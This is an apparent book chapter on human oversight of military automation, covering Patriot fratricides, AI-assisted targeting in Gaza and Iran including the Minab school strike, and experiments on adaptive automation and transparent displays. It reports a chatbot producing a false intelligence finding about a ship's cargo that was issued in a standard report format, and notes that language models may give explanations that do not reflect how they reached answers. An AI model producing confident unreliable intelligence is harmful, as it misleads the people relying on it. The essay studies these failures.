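In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep operators vigilant. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". His question led to a study by the Army Research Laboratory.

Hawley argued that the Army had misunderstood the job. In semi-automatic mode, operators take part in every engagement. In automatic mode, they have supervisory control, and must understand both what is in the sky and how the computer works well enough to overrule the computer. The Army thought this work was easier and needed less expertise. After 1991, it assigned less experienced soldiers to the crews and gave them less training.

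Hawley and colleagues use the term "undisciplined automation" for systems whose developers neglect how people and machines will work together. Patriot's automatic mode is a good example, since the engineers took it from a system with another purpose and gave operators little to do except stop it. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's displays, software and operating rules were better suited to a heavy missile attack than to airspace full of friendly aircraft.

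Undisciplined automation mostly moves human error to a higher level, where it can do more damage, rather than removing it. An operator who misjudges one track in semi-automatic mode endangers one aircraft, while a commander who misunderstands the automatic mode can cause a launch with an order that wasn't supposed to launch anything. Hawley and colleagues add that crews in automated systems talk to each other less, so they may be out of practice at working together when they suddenly have to.

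The two problems attributed to supervisory control, lost awareness and skill decay, develop at different speeds. An operator can lose awareness of the aircraft within a single shift and then have to regain it in what Vane called a minute of panic, but her skill at judging radar tracks fades over months or years.

Neither problem fits the shootdowns perfectly. The British summary doesn't suggest that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were bored or slow. They noticed the track, checked IFF and fired in time. Their awareness was poor because the information never reached the van, so being more alert would have helped little. It is also doubtful that their skills decayed, since short, rigid training may never have given them those skills. Hawley's case is stronger on misplaced trust, which his laboratory identified as a major contributor to the shootdowns, and strongest on training.

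After the war, a warrant officer on the investigating team told Hawley that his 1992 paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". The original was never published, and the 2005 version cites later research and the shootdowns, so outsiders can't easily check how specific the prediction was. Hawley says that his field is good at predicting what kinds of errors will happen but poor at predicting when or how many.

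### What the drills left out

The Army's boards of inquiry criticized training that "emphasize[d] rote drills rather than high-level judgment". Soldiers learned which response went with which symbol and practised until they could give it quickly. Hawley argues that this made them as brittle as the computer, since both did well on familiar cases and badly on unfamiliar ones.

Hawley and colleagues divide what an operator has to learn into facts and rules, tactical judgment, and the procedures for carrying out a decision. They found that the Army taught the rules in classrooms and the procedures in simulators but gave little attention to judgment. A trainee might know the definition of an anti-radiation missile and how to launch against one, yet never have practised judging whether such a missile was likely at a given place and time.

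One recommendation is deliberate practice, in which a coach sets realistic problems, gives detailed feedback and allows plenty of time to improve. Much of the research behind this comes from chess and sport, where players find out quickly whether a move worked. A Patriot operator, by contrast, might serve for years without meeting a false missile track, so she learns little about them on watch and has to practice on them in a simulator.

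If every simulator exercise ends in a missile attack, trainees learn that missile symbols are usually right, which was probably far from true of anti-radiation symbols over Kuwait. The British board found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained but had concentrated on recognising generic threats instead of false alarms. Better exercises might contain hundreds of ordinary flights and several false missile tracks, and some might have no attack. Others would still need real attacks, or trainees would learn to dismiss every alarm.

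Staffing limits what any training course can achieve. Expertise takes years, but Hawley says that routine Army postings move people out of air battle jobs before they become really good at them. In his view, a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever authority the crew has on paper.

### What the Army changed, and what Hawley still found wanting

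The quickest change came after a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. There were no more Patriot launches in the war. The restriction protected friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile may arrive before a unit can get permission, so Hawley says the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles. The Air Force still controlled Patriot launches when Hawley wrote in 2017.

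The Army then added oversight to the chain of decisions before a launch. It put incidents like those of 2003 into its training and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thinks the Army's most important change was accepting that the system could be wrong.

Hawley still found many shortcomings in 2017. Courses weren't much longer, and the Army had added most of the new material to an old curriculum. It hadn't adopted the new training approaches that specialists had recommended, and crews still moved on too soon. During tests of software upgrades, crews continued to make mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events didn't follow the script. Hawley gives no figures for these tests, so it is unclear whether the mistakes had become rarer.

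He also blames the way the military buys equipment. Developers fix the requirements at the start and leave most of the realistic testing until the design is almost finished. By the time a test shows that operators can't follow what the automation is doing, there is seldom money or time to redesign the system, so the training staff have to deal with the problem.

Bode and Watts (2021) studied 28 air defence systems in *Meaning-less Human Control* and concluded that automation has left operators with roles that are minimal yet impossibly complex. They think an operator needs to understand the situation and how the system chooses targets, and be able to question its choices. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado didn't have the wider air picture, and by Hawley's account the tactical director didn't grasp what the system would do once a launcher was ready. Better training could have helped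 the director, but the crew that shot down the Tornado also needed its missing radio equipment.

### The missiles that Patriot stopped

Patriot also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

The 2003 results are better evidence than the Army had in 1991. President George H. W. Bush claimed at the time that Patriot had shot down 41 of 42 Scuds, but a congressional investigation later put the number lower, according to MIT Technology Review. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews the long argument that followed. The 2003 results rest on observations by other sensors as well as Patriot's own, but the missiles Iraq fired that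 year were relatively slow and didn't break up in flight as the Scuds had.

Despite his criticism, Hawley doesn't want to abolish automatic mode. If many ballistic missiles arrive together, operators who insist on approving each shot could be overwhelmed, and trusting the system too little could be as deadly as trusting it too much. Such attacks remain a real possibility. U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM Forces Defeat Missiles, Drones Launched by Iran* (2026) reports that Iran fired seven ballistic missiles towards Kuwait and Bahrain on 5 June 2026, nearly as many as Patriot engaged in the 2003 campaign. The statement doesn't specify which weapons intercepted them or what mode those weapons were in.

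Reserving automatic mode for ballistic missiles and requiring approval for everything else wouldn't have prevented either shootdown. The system reported a ballistic missile before it shot down the F/A-18, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado approved the launch. The Defense Science Board wanted the military to give operators more control, repair IFF, connect its air defence systems better and set up safe corridors for returning aircraft. Corridors would work even in automatic mode, as long as they were programmed into the system, because people would have decided what to protect before an engagement began.

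## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

Unlike Patriot crews, who had to judge objects already in the air, officers in Gaza from 2023 and in Iran in 2026 approved strikes on people and buildings that software had often helped to select beforehand. Such software is a decision-support system, which gathers information, ranks options or makes recommendations but leaves the formal decision to a person. The officer who approves a strike is therefore in the loop, but she may never have seen the target, and most of what she knows about it may have come through the software.

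### From raw data to a nominated target

Suppose an officer has to approve a strike on a building that the system lists as an enemy warehouse. The table outlines how the building could have reached her screen. Systems differ, and analysts may carry out or check any of the steps.

| Step | What the software does | What the officer may never see |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Takes in satellite images, drone video, intercepted calls and database entries | Anything stored in a system that the software can't read |
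| Match | Joins the reports that seem to concern the same building | Reports that it joined wrongly or left out |
| Label | Classifies the building as a military warehouse | How old the evidence is, and what else the building could be |
| Rank | Scores each target and drops those below a threshold | Who set the threshold, and why |
| Package | Proposes an aim point and a weapon | Which details support the label and which merely follow from it |

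Suppose the warehouse closed in 2019 and a clinic moved in, but the database still lists the building as a warehouse. The software can attach that entry to a recent image of the roof, give the building a high priority, choose a bomb suited to a warehouse and draft a legal justification for the attack. The officer sees several pieces of information that seem to agree, but they all depend on the same outdated entry.

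She could ask for the original reports. Whether she does depends on how much time she has, what her superiors expect and whether anything in the summary looks odd. In this case, nothing looks odd. She can know every figure in the summary (level 1) and still be wrong about what the building is (level 2). Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, is of limited help because it deals mainly with weapons, not with software that nominates targets for them.

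### Two accounts of Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli system that marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, according to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). The account comes from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war.

They say the army gave the software data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learned what these people had in common, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Anyone above a threshold became a potential target. A book by an Israeli intelligence commander describes a similar machine, without naming Lavender, and gives examples of what might raise a person's rating, such as changing phones every few months or being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

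Early in the war, officers checked several hundred of the software's choices by hand and found that about 90% were right about the person's link to Hamas. About two weeks in, the army let officers adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had marked someone. The remaining check took about 20 seconds. An officer whom the magazine calls B. listened to check that the target's voice was male, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. He did this dozens of times a day and said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

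Fifty checks of 20 seconds each take about 17 minutes, so lack of time doesn't fully explain why the checks were so short. B. probably had other duties, but the army had also decided that a 20-second check was enough. He described superiors shouting for more targets and said that officers lowered the threshold on days when they had too few.

The check could catch a mistake only when the software had marked a woman. Suppose the software marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 20 of those 100 are women. Removing the women leaves 80 mistakes among 980 names, so the error rate falls only from 10% to about 8%. B. said most mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to his son, his brother or some other man, whose voice would pass the check.

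An error rate of 10% among 37,000 people would mean 3,700 were wrongly marked. But 37,000 was the list's peak size, the army didn't strike everyone on it, and the error rate may have been higher for much of the list. Lowering the threshold adds people whom the software rates as less likely to be militants, so a sample from the top of the list gives little information about them.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject the magazine's account. In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army may attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and it says commanders assess the expected civilian harm from each strike. But the officers told the magazine that the army had set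 a fixed limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

The accounts partly agree, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). In both, software brings intelligence together and a person then makes a decision. Both could be right about the checks, because officers don't always do what a directive requires. But they contradict each other on whether the software rates people. On that point the magazine has some evidence besides its sources. It obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli commander described ranking people by how closely they resemble known militants, and said the army had first used the system in 2021.

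The officers' accounts are not entirely consistent. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, yet others dated the sweeping approval of Lavender to about two weeks into the war. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, says that nobody can fully check these claims without access to the systems, but finds that the evidence points to AI serving speed more than accuracy.

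If the officers are right, "automation bias" describes only part of what happened. B. said that they checked more carefully at first and stopped doing so once the software seemed to be right most of the time, which resembles the complacency of drivers in automated cars. But the army had also told them to treat the software's choices almost as orders. An officer who follows such an instruction may not be biased, and training her to be more sceptical would achieve little unless she could act on her doubts.

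One officer defended the policy by saying that verifying a junior militant wasn't worth the staff time. B. said he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is an argument for using the software, since grief can bias a person's judgement too. It's a weaker argument for dropping the checks, because an officer who is too upset to choose targets could still notice that someone else was now using a target's phone.

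### Do people check when they are free to?

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, tested whether people defer to a machine when they have not been ordered to. Participants controlled a simulated armed drone. They saw eight photographs for less than a second each, every one marked with a symbol as friend or foe. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to decide from memory whether to fire. A robot then gave its opinion, and they could change their decision.

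The robot's opinions were random, and the researchers had told participants that it could be wrong. They had also shown participants pictures of civilians and of the destruction drone strikes cause, so that they would take the task seriously. When the robot disagreed, people still reversed their decision 58% of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 participants and 67% of the time in an online one with 423. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

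Deferring to software is sometimes the right choice. Suppose an officer is right 70% of the time, her software is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the software is right about 79% of the time, so she should usually defer. If the software is only guessing, she is right in 70% of disagreements and should keep her view. Holbrook's participants couldn't tell whether their adviser was reliable or guessing, and most acted as if it were reliable.

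Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a larger experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to the enemy. Some then saw advice from a human analyst and others from an AI system, and they could change their answers. People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

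This suggests that a short introductory course could make officers trust AI more than they should. But the experiment compared people who already differed in knowledge, and they may have differed in other ways too. To find out what a course does, researchers would have to give it to a randomly chosen half of the participants.

Neither experiment shows how often officers defer to real targeting software. The participants were mostly ordinary members of the public making quick judgements, with no superior to answer to and no file to open. Professionals might check more carefully, or they might be so used to the software that they check less. Defense One (2026) describes similar results from research on language models at Wharton, an American business school. People who used the models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was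 wrong.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States used AI on a large scale in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Its main tool was the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces.

Maven combines satellite imagery, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in one interface, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). It then classifies targets, recommends weapons and generates strike packages. Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, ranks the targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials confirmed that Maven helped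 to identify the most important targets and choose weapons. But early in the war, the Pentagon hadn't explained exactly how it was using Claude, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in that time would have had an average of about 86 seconds for each. This figure doesn't measure how long reviewers actually spent on each target, because the average depends on how many people reviewed the targets and when they started. The staff numbers in the table are invented.

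| Reviewers at work at any time | Period of review | Average time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| 20 | 24 hours | 29 minutes |
| 100 | 24 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 20 | 10 days | 4.8 hours |

The table assumes that only one person handles each target. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander all have to examine it, they share that time. An average can also hide a bottleneck. A commander who personally approved all 1,000 targets on the day would have 86 seconds for each, even if a hundred analysts had spent hours preparing them.

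Some of the targeting work must have happened before the war. Military Times, citing the Washington Post, reports that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, which is fewer than the number of targets hit. Planning ahead gives people more time to check a target, but the target can change before the strike, so someone who studied a building for five hours in January could still be wrong about it in February.

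On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI supports (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Judging whether they are right about Iran would require knowing how many people reviewed the targets, how long they took and how many targets they rejected. The number rejected is especially informative because if reviewers approved all of 1,000 nominations, either the list was remarkably good or the review was a weak check.

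### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, an Iranian military force, and its building had once been part of the same compound. Satellite images showed that by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance.

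The Pentagon hasn't published its investigation of the school strike in Iran, so almost everything known about the findings comes from anonymous officials. In mid-October 2026, the Pentagon planned to hold the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. AP (2026) reported in July that President Donald Trump said he hadn't read the report and didn't think the United States was responsible. AP also found that nobody had established how many munitions hit the school.

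The officials' accounts agree that the targeting data were out of date. An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, according to Bloomberg's reporting, summarised in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The Los Angeles Times also identified the missed note and the unconnected systems as the central failures, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. So someone in the American military knew that the site had changed, but this information never reached the people who approved the strike.

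CNN's sources added in July that the commanders had been careless as well as uninformed. The targeting system carried warnings that some records were old and needed a new review. Three people told CNN that senior commanders approved some of these targets anyway, and two of the three attributed this to "expediency". *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that much of the data was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites until later.

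If CNN's sources are right, this was only partly a loss of awareness, which Endsley distinguishes from the decision that follows it. The commanders didn't know that the building was a school, but they had reason to know that their information was poor. Better information about Minab would have helped, and so would a rule against striking any target with an expired record until someone has looked at a recent image.

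Such a rule needn't have delayed the war for long. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 records carried a warning and each took half an hour to check. Twenty-five analysts could check them all in one eight-hour shift. Without the rule, a commander learns very little about any one record from a warning that appears on 400 of them, and she might start to ignore it.

Nobody has shown that Maven nominated the school, and The New Indian Express notes that the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system independently decided to attack it. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans rather than AI. Bloomberg later reported that investigators had found over-reliance on AI to be a contributing factor, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. These findings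 are compatible, since over-reliance is a human error. But it's not clear what the investigators meant by over-reliance. Officers may have accepted Maven's ranking without looking further, or assumed that a modern system would contain current data.

Even if Maven put the school on the list, the software may have worked as designed, processing an old record correctly but producing a wrong target. Skraaning and Jamieson would call that a systemic failure.

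### A chatbot's finding in an official format

A second case from the Iran war involved an intelligence report that a person wrote with AI. According to the CNN story *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), the American military circulated intelligence in the spring of 2026 that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

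Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence and produced a wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls this an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, although nobody has reported what checks the analyst made. The label doesn't fit the officers who received the report, because they apparently didn't know a machine had helped write it. They trusted a format that normally means a trained person has weighed the sources. The Gettysburg's crew similarly trusted an IFF display without knowing that the equipment was faulty.

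The incident also supports human review, since people caught the mistake, though very late. CNN's account doesn't show what made them look again. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* adds that officials familiar with these systems know of no single standard for checking AI output. A label disclosing the chatbot's part would have been an easy way to make readers look sooner, though they might start to ignore such labels if everything carried one.

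Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad officers failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from. One source for CNN's story judged that the incident had almost started a war. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was really carrying.

### What learned models add

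The British board of inquiry into the Tornado shootdown could examine Patriot's definition of an anti-radiation missile and object that it was too broad. A learned model has a large set of numbers instead of a definition, and a computer adjusts them until the model's answers match a set of examples. An expert examining those numbers usually can't tell why the model rated one man at 85 and his neighbour at 40.

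Lavender's errors may come from its training data. One of +972's sources said the data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he didn't consider militants. A model trained on such data will tend to give high ratings to other civilians whose phone records look like theirs. An officer who sees only the rating can't notice this, but she might suspect it if she saw the evidence for twenty targets in a row and half of them drove ambulances.

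She also finds it harder to build a mental model of the machine. A radar operator can learn that the equipment performs badly in heavy rain, but a machine-learning model's failures may follow no pattern that a person would recognise. A software update can also change when the model fails, so what she learned last month may no longer apply.

Older military AI mostly did one task with data chosen for that task, as a speaker in PBS's *The hidden dangers of AI in modern warfare* explains, but general language models are now part of decision-support systems. A program that labels a blurred shape "vehicle, 55%" at least indicates how uncertain the label is, while a language model can write equally fluently about good and bad evidence. If an officer asks the model for its reasons, its explanation may not describe how it reached the answer. When the same system ranks a target and drafts the legal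 case for striking it, the draft isn't an independent check on the ranking.

But opacity probably matters less than critics sometimes suggest. Patriot's rules were readable in principle, yet its crews didn't know them well enough to predict what the computer would do. People can't fully explain their own judgements either. Developers can test a learned model on thousands of known cases, which is roughly what Israeli officers did with their sample. However, such a test measures average accuracy, while the officer has to judge one man or one building. At Minab, as far as anyone knows, the error was in an ordinary database entry that any analyst could have read.

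### The case for combining the data

Minab could also be an argument for more software of this kind. A system that read all the databases could have shown the officer that the analyst's note and the satellite images contradicted the old entry. The Tornado might have survived if the Patriot crew had seen the wider air picture, and the captain of the Vincennes might have waited if his large screen had shown the Airbus climbing. No staff can read everything that satellites, drones and intercepts produce. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, has said that AI helps his personnel process this material quickly while humans keep the final authority.

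The claim that such a system widens a commander's awareness is plausible, but whether it does depends on how she uses the time it saves. Suppose 40 analysts each work ten hours a day and need four hours to prepare a target, so they finish 100 a day. If software cuts preparation to one hour, they can either prepare 100 targets and spend three extra hours checking each one, or prepare 400 and check them no better than before. According to the officers, the Israeli army mostly chose more targets. The first day in Iran suggests a similar choice, but without staff numbers this is a guess.

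A combined picture can also look more complete than it is. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting picks up less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. The outlet also reported figures from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. If Maven's errors and the analysts' errors were unrelated and the question had only two possible answers, the analyst would be right in about 78% of disagreements. An analyst who habitually deferred to software like that would make the result worse. Maven may well have improved since then, but an officer needs to know its current accuracy for the kind of target she is assessing.

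The military has responded to Minab partly with more automation. Keating, citing Bloomberg, reports that Palantir, which builds Maven, has changed the software so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), Central Command has also tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

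This could work well if the new check reads sources that the old one missed. If it only checks the same database, it will confirm the same mistake. Officers may also take the absence of a warning as proof that a record is current. Suppose they used to catch half of the outdated records themselves, but now stop looking and rely on the software. If it flags 90% of those records, they will miss 10% instead of 50%, but if it flags only 40%, they will miss 60%. The military could test which case is closer to the truth by planting outdated records in an exercise, including some that the software can't detect, and counting how many the officers catch.

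## Experiments with supervisors of unmanned vehicles: adaptive automation and transparent displays

Armies want one soldier to supervise several drones and ground robots at once, although she can look closely at only one at a time. Researchers have tested two main ways to help her keep track of them. Adaptive automation takes over part of her work when she seems overloaded. A more transparent display shows more about what the automation is doing, why, and how uncertain its conclusions are, which should help her decide when to override it. Both have improved people's performance in simulators. There is less evidence that they help people catch the automation's mistakes, and nearly all of it concerns displays.

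### How many vehicles can one person supervise?

Researchers use a simple estimate called fan-out. It depends on two quantities that Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, describe. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can do without the operator's attention, and interaction time is how long she needs each time she deals with it. While one vehicle runs by itself she can deal with others, so:

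fan-out = 1 + (neglect time ÷ interaction time)

Suppose a drone can fly alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of its supervisor's time (all times here are invented). She can deal with six other drones during those 120 seconds, so the fan-out is seven. For a mixed group, she can add up the share of her time that each vehicle takes. A drone takes 20 seconds in every 140, or about 14%, and a ground robot that needs 10 seconds in every 100 takes 10%. Four drones and three robots would take about 87% of her time.

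The operator could manage seven drones only if they needed her strictly in turn, and she would be busy every second. If they need her at random times and for varying lengths of time, a drone waits about 32 seconds on average for her attention, according to a standard queueing model. With four drones, the average wait is about 11 seconds. Barnes and colleagues think neglect time and interaction time are useful only when people can predict what will need their attention, which they seldom can in combat.

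Interaction time must also include the time the operator spends working out what the drone has been doing. If that takes another 20 seconds before she can give an instruction, the interaction time doubles and the fan-out falls from seven to four. An operator who regains awareness faster can supervise more vehicles, so a clearer display could help as much as a better autopilot.

Better automation raises the fan-out, but some faults go unnoticed for longer. If each drone can fly for ten minutes by itself, the formula allows 31 of them. That works for drones that signal when they need her. A fault that triggers no signal goes unnoticed until her next visit, on average five minutes later, compared with one minute for the older drones. The formula estimates how many vehicles she can serve, which may be far more than she can understand.

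Experiments confirm that people perform worse with more vehicles. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) summarises an Army study in which people with three vehicles found fewer targets than people with one and were less likely to finish their missions on time.

One way around the limit is to put a software agent in charge of the vehicles and have the operator supervise the agent. Barnes and colleagues describe one such agent, RoboLeader, which monitors a group of robots and suggests changes of plan. The operator has fewer things to deal with, but there is another computer between her and the vehicles, so even more of what she knows depends on what the software passes on.

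### Taking over when the operator misses something

Adaptive automation needs a trigger, which can be a drop in the operator's performance, a signal from her body, a model's prediction that she will be overloaded, or an event such as a missile launch. Events are easy to detect, but they don't show whether she is coping. Barnes and colleagues distinguish adaptive automation from adjustable autonomy, in which the operator decides when to hand over a task. That keeps her in charge, but if she is overloaded enough to miss an approaching drone, she may also be too busy to ask for help.

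Parasuraman and colleagues used participants' performance as the trigger for automation. Sixteen young adults each completed twelve five-minute missions supervising a drone and a ground robot. The drone found 20 possible targets per mission, and participants had six seconds to identify each one before it vanished. The robot stopped seven times and waited for instructions. Participants also had to answer their own call sign on the radio and press a key if an icon on the map jumped to a new position.

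The trigger was based on whether people noticed the jumping icons. This is closer to level 1 awareness than where people look, which is what driver monitoring systems check. The test was hard. In a preliminary experiment without automation, people noticed about 35% of the jumps that happened while they were working on the drone's targets, and only 13% of those that happened while the robot's status bar was flashing.

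In the static condition, software always took over identifying the targets halfway through a mission, while in the manual condition it never did. In the adaptive condition, it took over at that point only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four jumps. A spoken and written message announced the takeover. Participants still had to follow what the drone found because they later had to choose a safe route for a platoon.

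| Measure | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps noticed after the halfway point | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Awareness questions answered correctly after the halfway point | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload for the mission, from 0 to 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The software clearly helped. People who used it had less to do and apparently also knew more about the battlefield, since the awareness questions covered matters such as whether a given sector contained enemy troops. But some of the gain may only reflect having more time to answer. Guessing on these yes-or-no questions would give a score of about 50%, and people working manually scored much lower, which suggests that they left many questions unanswered.

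The experiment is good evidence for the software but weak evidence for adapting it to the person. Participants noticed more jumps in the adaptive condition than in the static one and rated their workload lower, while the difference on the awareness questions was not significant. But the two conditions were almost identical, because the software took over in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, at the same point as in the static ones. Noticing every jump in the other four missions would have raised the average by less than four percentage points, and the gap was 15. Parasuraman and colleagues also got the same results when they left out the participants who hadn't needed help. The gap must have another cause, possibly chance, although the statistical test made that look unlikely (p < .02).

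Four jumps are also too few to judge an operator by. Someone who notices half of all jumps on average would still miss at least three out of four about 31% of the time, and so get help she didn't need. Waiting for more evidence would delay help for operators who are struggling.

Once the software took over the task, it kept it until the mission ended, so the experiment never tested returning the task to the operator. In the scheme Barnes and colleagues describe, software returns control when the overload or emergency is over, under rules the operator agreed to before the mission. Returning the task would give her some practice and a reason to look at the targets again. It could also surprise her with a task she had stopped thinking about, as happened in the navigation experiment when the expert system failed.

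### Showing what the machine is doing, why and what it expects

In 2014 Jessie Chen, a researcher at the US Army Research Laboratory, and her colleagues proposed a model of what a display should show about an intelligent agent. They called it Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency, or SAT, and based its three levels partly on Endsley's. The examples in the table are invented.

| Level | What the display shows | Example |
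|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current state, goal and plan | Two drones will search the harbour, flying in from the north |
| 2 | Its reasons and the constraints it considered | This is the fastest route that avoids the storm |
| 3 | What it expects, how likely success is and how uncertain the forecast is | They will arrive in 12 minutes, or 20 if the wind changes |

Endsley's levels build on each other, but Chen's are independent. A display can give a forecast without any reasons for it.

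Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* with students who directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For every mission, an agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup, and the student decided which to use. Each student worked with three displays. The first showed basic information about the plans, the second added the agent's reasoning, and the third added the agent's forecasts and their uncertainty to both.

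A test like this has to count correct acceptances of good advice separately from correct rejections of bad advice. Suppose the agent's first choice is right in 70 of 100 missions. An operator who always accepts it accepts all 70 good plans and all 30 bad ones, so she is right 70 times. Another operator accepts 63 of the good plans and rejects 21 of the bad ones, so she is right 84 times. A more persuasive display could make the second operator accept more good plans and more bad ones, and the problem would show up only in the count of correct rejections.

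*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of three military research programmes, reports that students in Mercado's experiment did best with the fullest display, both at following the agent when it was right and at overruling it when it was wrong. Mercado and colleagues found no increase in response time or workload with the extra information.

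Stowers and colleagues replicated the study with a slightly different display and separated the uncertainty from the forecasts. Students again performed best with everything on the screen, but they took longer to decide. A few extra seconds hardly matter to someone planning a patrol, but they might be too many for a Patriot crew with a minute to judge a missile symbol.

In experiments with RoboLeader, participants guided a convoy while the agent suggested changes of route. Some saw only the suggestion, some also saw a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead", and others saw the reason and the age of the report, such as "1 hour". The reason alone made people less complacent and improved their choice of route. Adding the age removed the benefit, as participants who saw it did about as badly as those who got no reason. They also reported more trust in the agent than those who got only the reason.

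The age of a fog report is hard to interpret, because after an hour the fog might have cleared or spread. The participants also knew nothing about the alternative route, so they had little to weigh the report against. In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the agent's reasons no longer helped much. The reasons seemed to worsen performance among people whose questionnaire answers suggested that they were prone to complacency.

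In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, Bhaskara (2017) reviewed five studies of this kind for Australia's defence science agency. Showing the agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but in some studies more information made it worse. Most of the studies found no effect on response time or workload. The results on trust conflicted. In Stowers's study, the uncertainty information made people rate the system as less usable.

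Five studies are too few to settle how much a display should show. They also share methods and researchers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent laboratories would be. In an experiment from outside this group, by Helldin and colleagues, information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty helped people classify targets correctly but slowed their decisions and increased their workload.

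### Awareness of the machine or of the world?

Only one of the five studies that Bhaskara reviewed, by Selkowitz and colleagues, measured situation awareness. They studied a simulated robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. The 2018 review describes an experiment of theirs in which participants watched a virtual landscape for threats, kept track of the robot on a separate display, and answered SAGAT-style questions about the robot.

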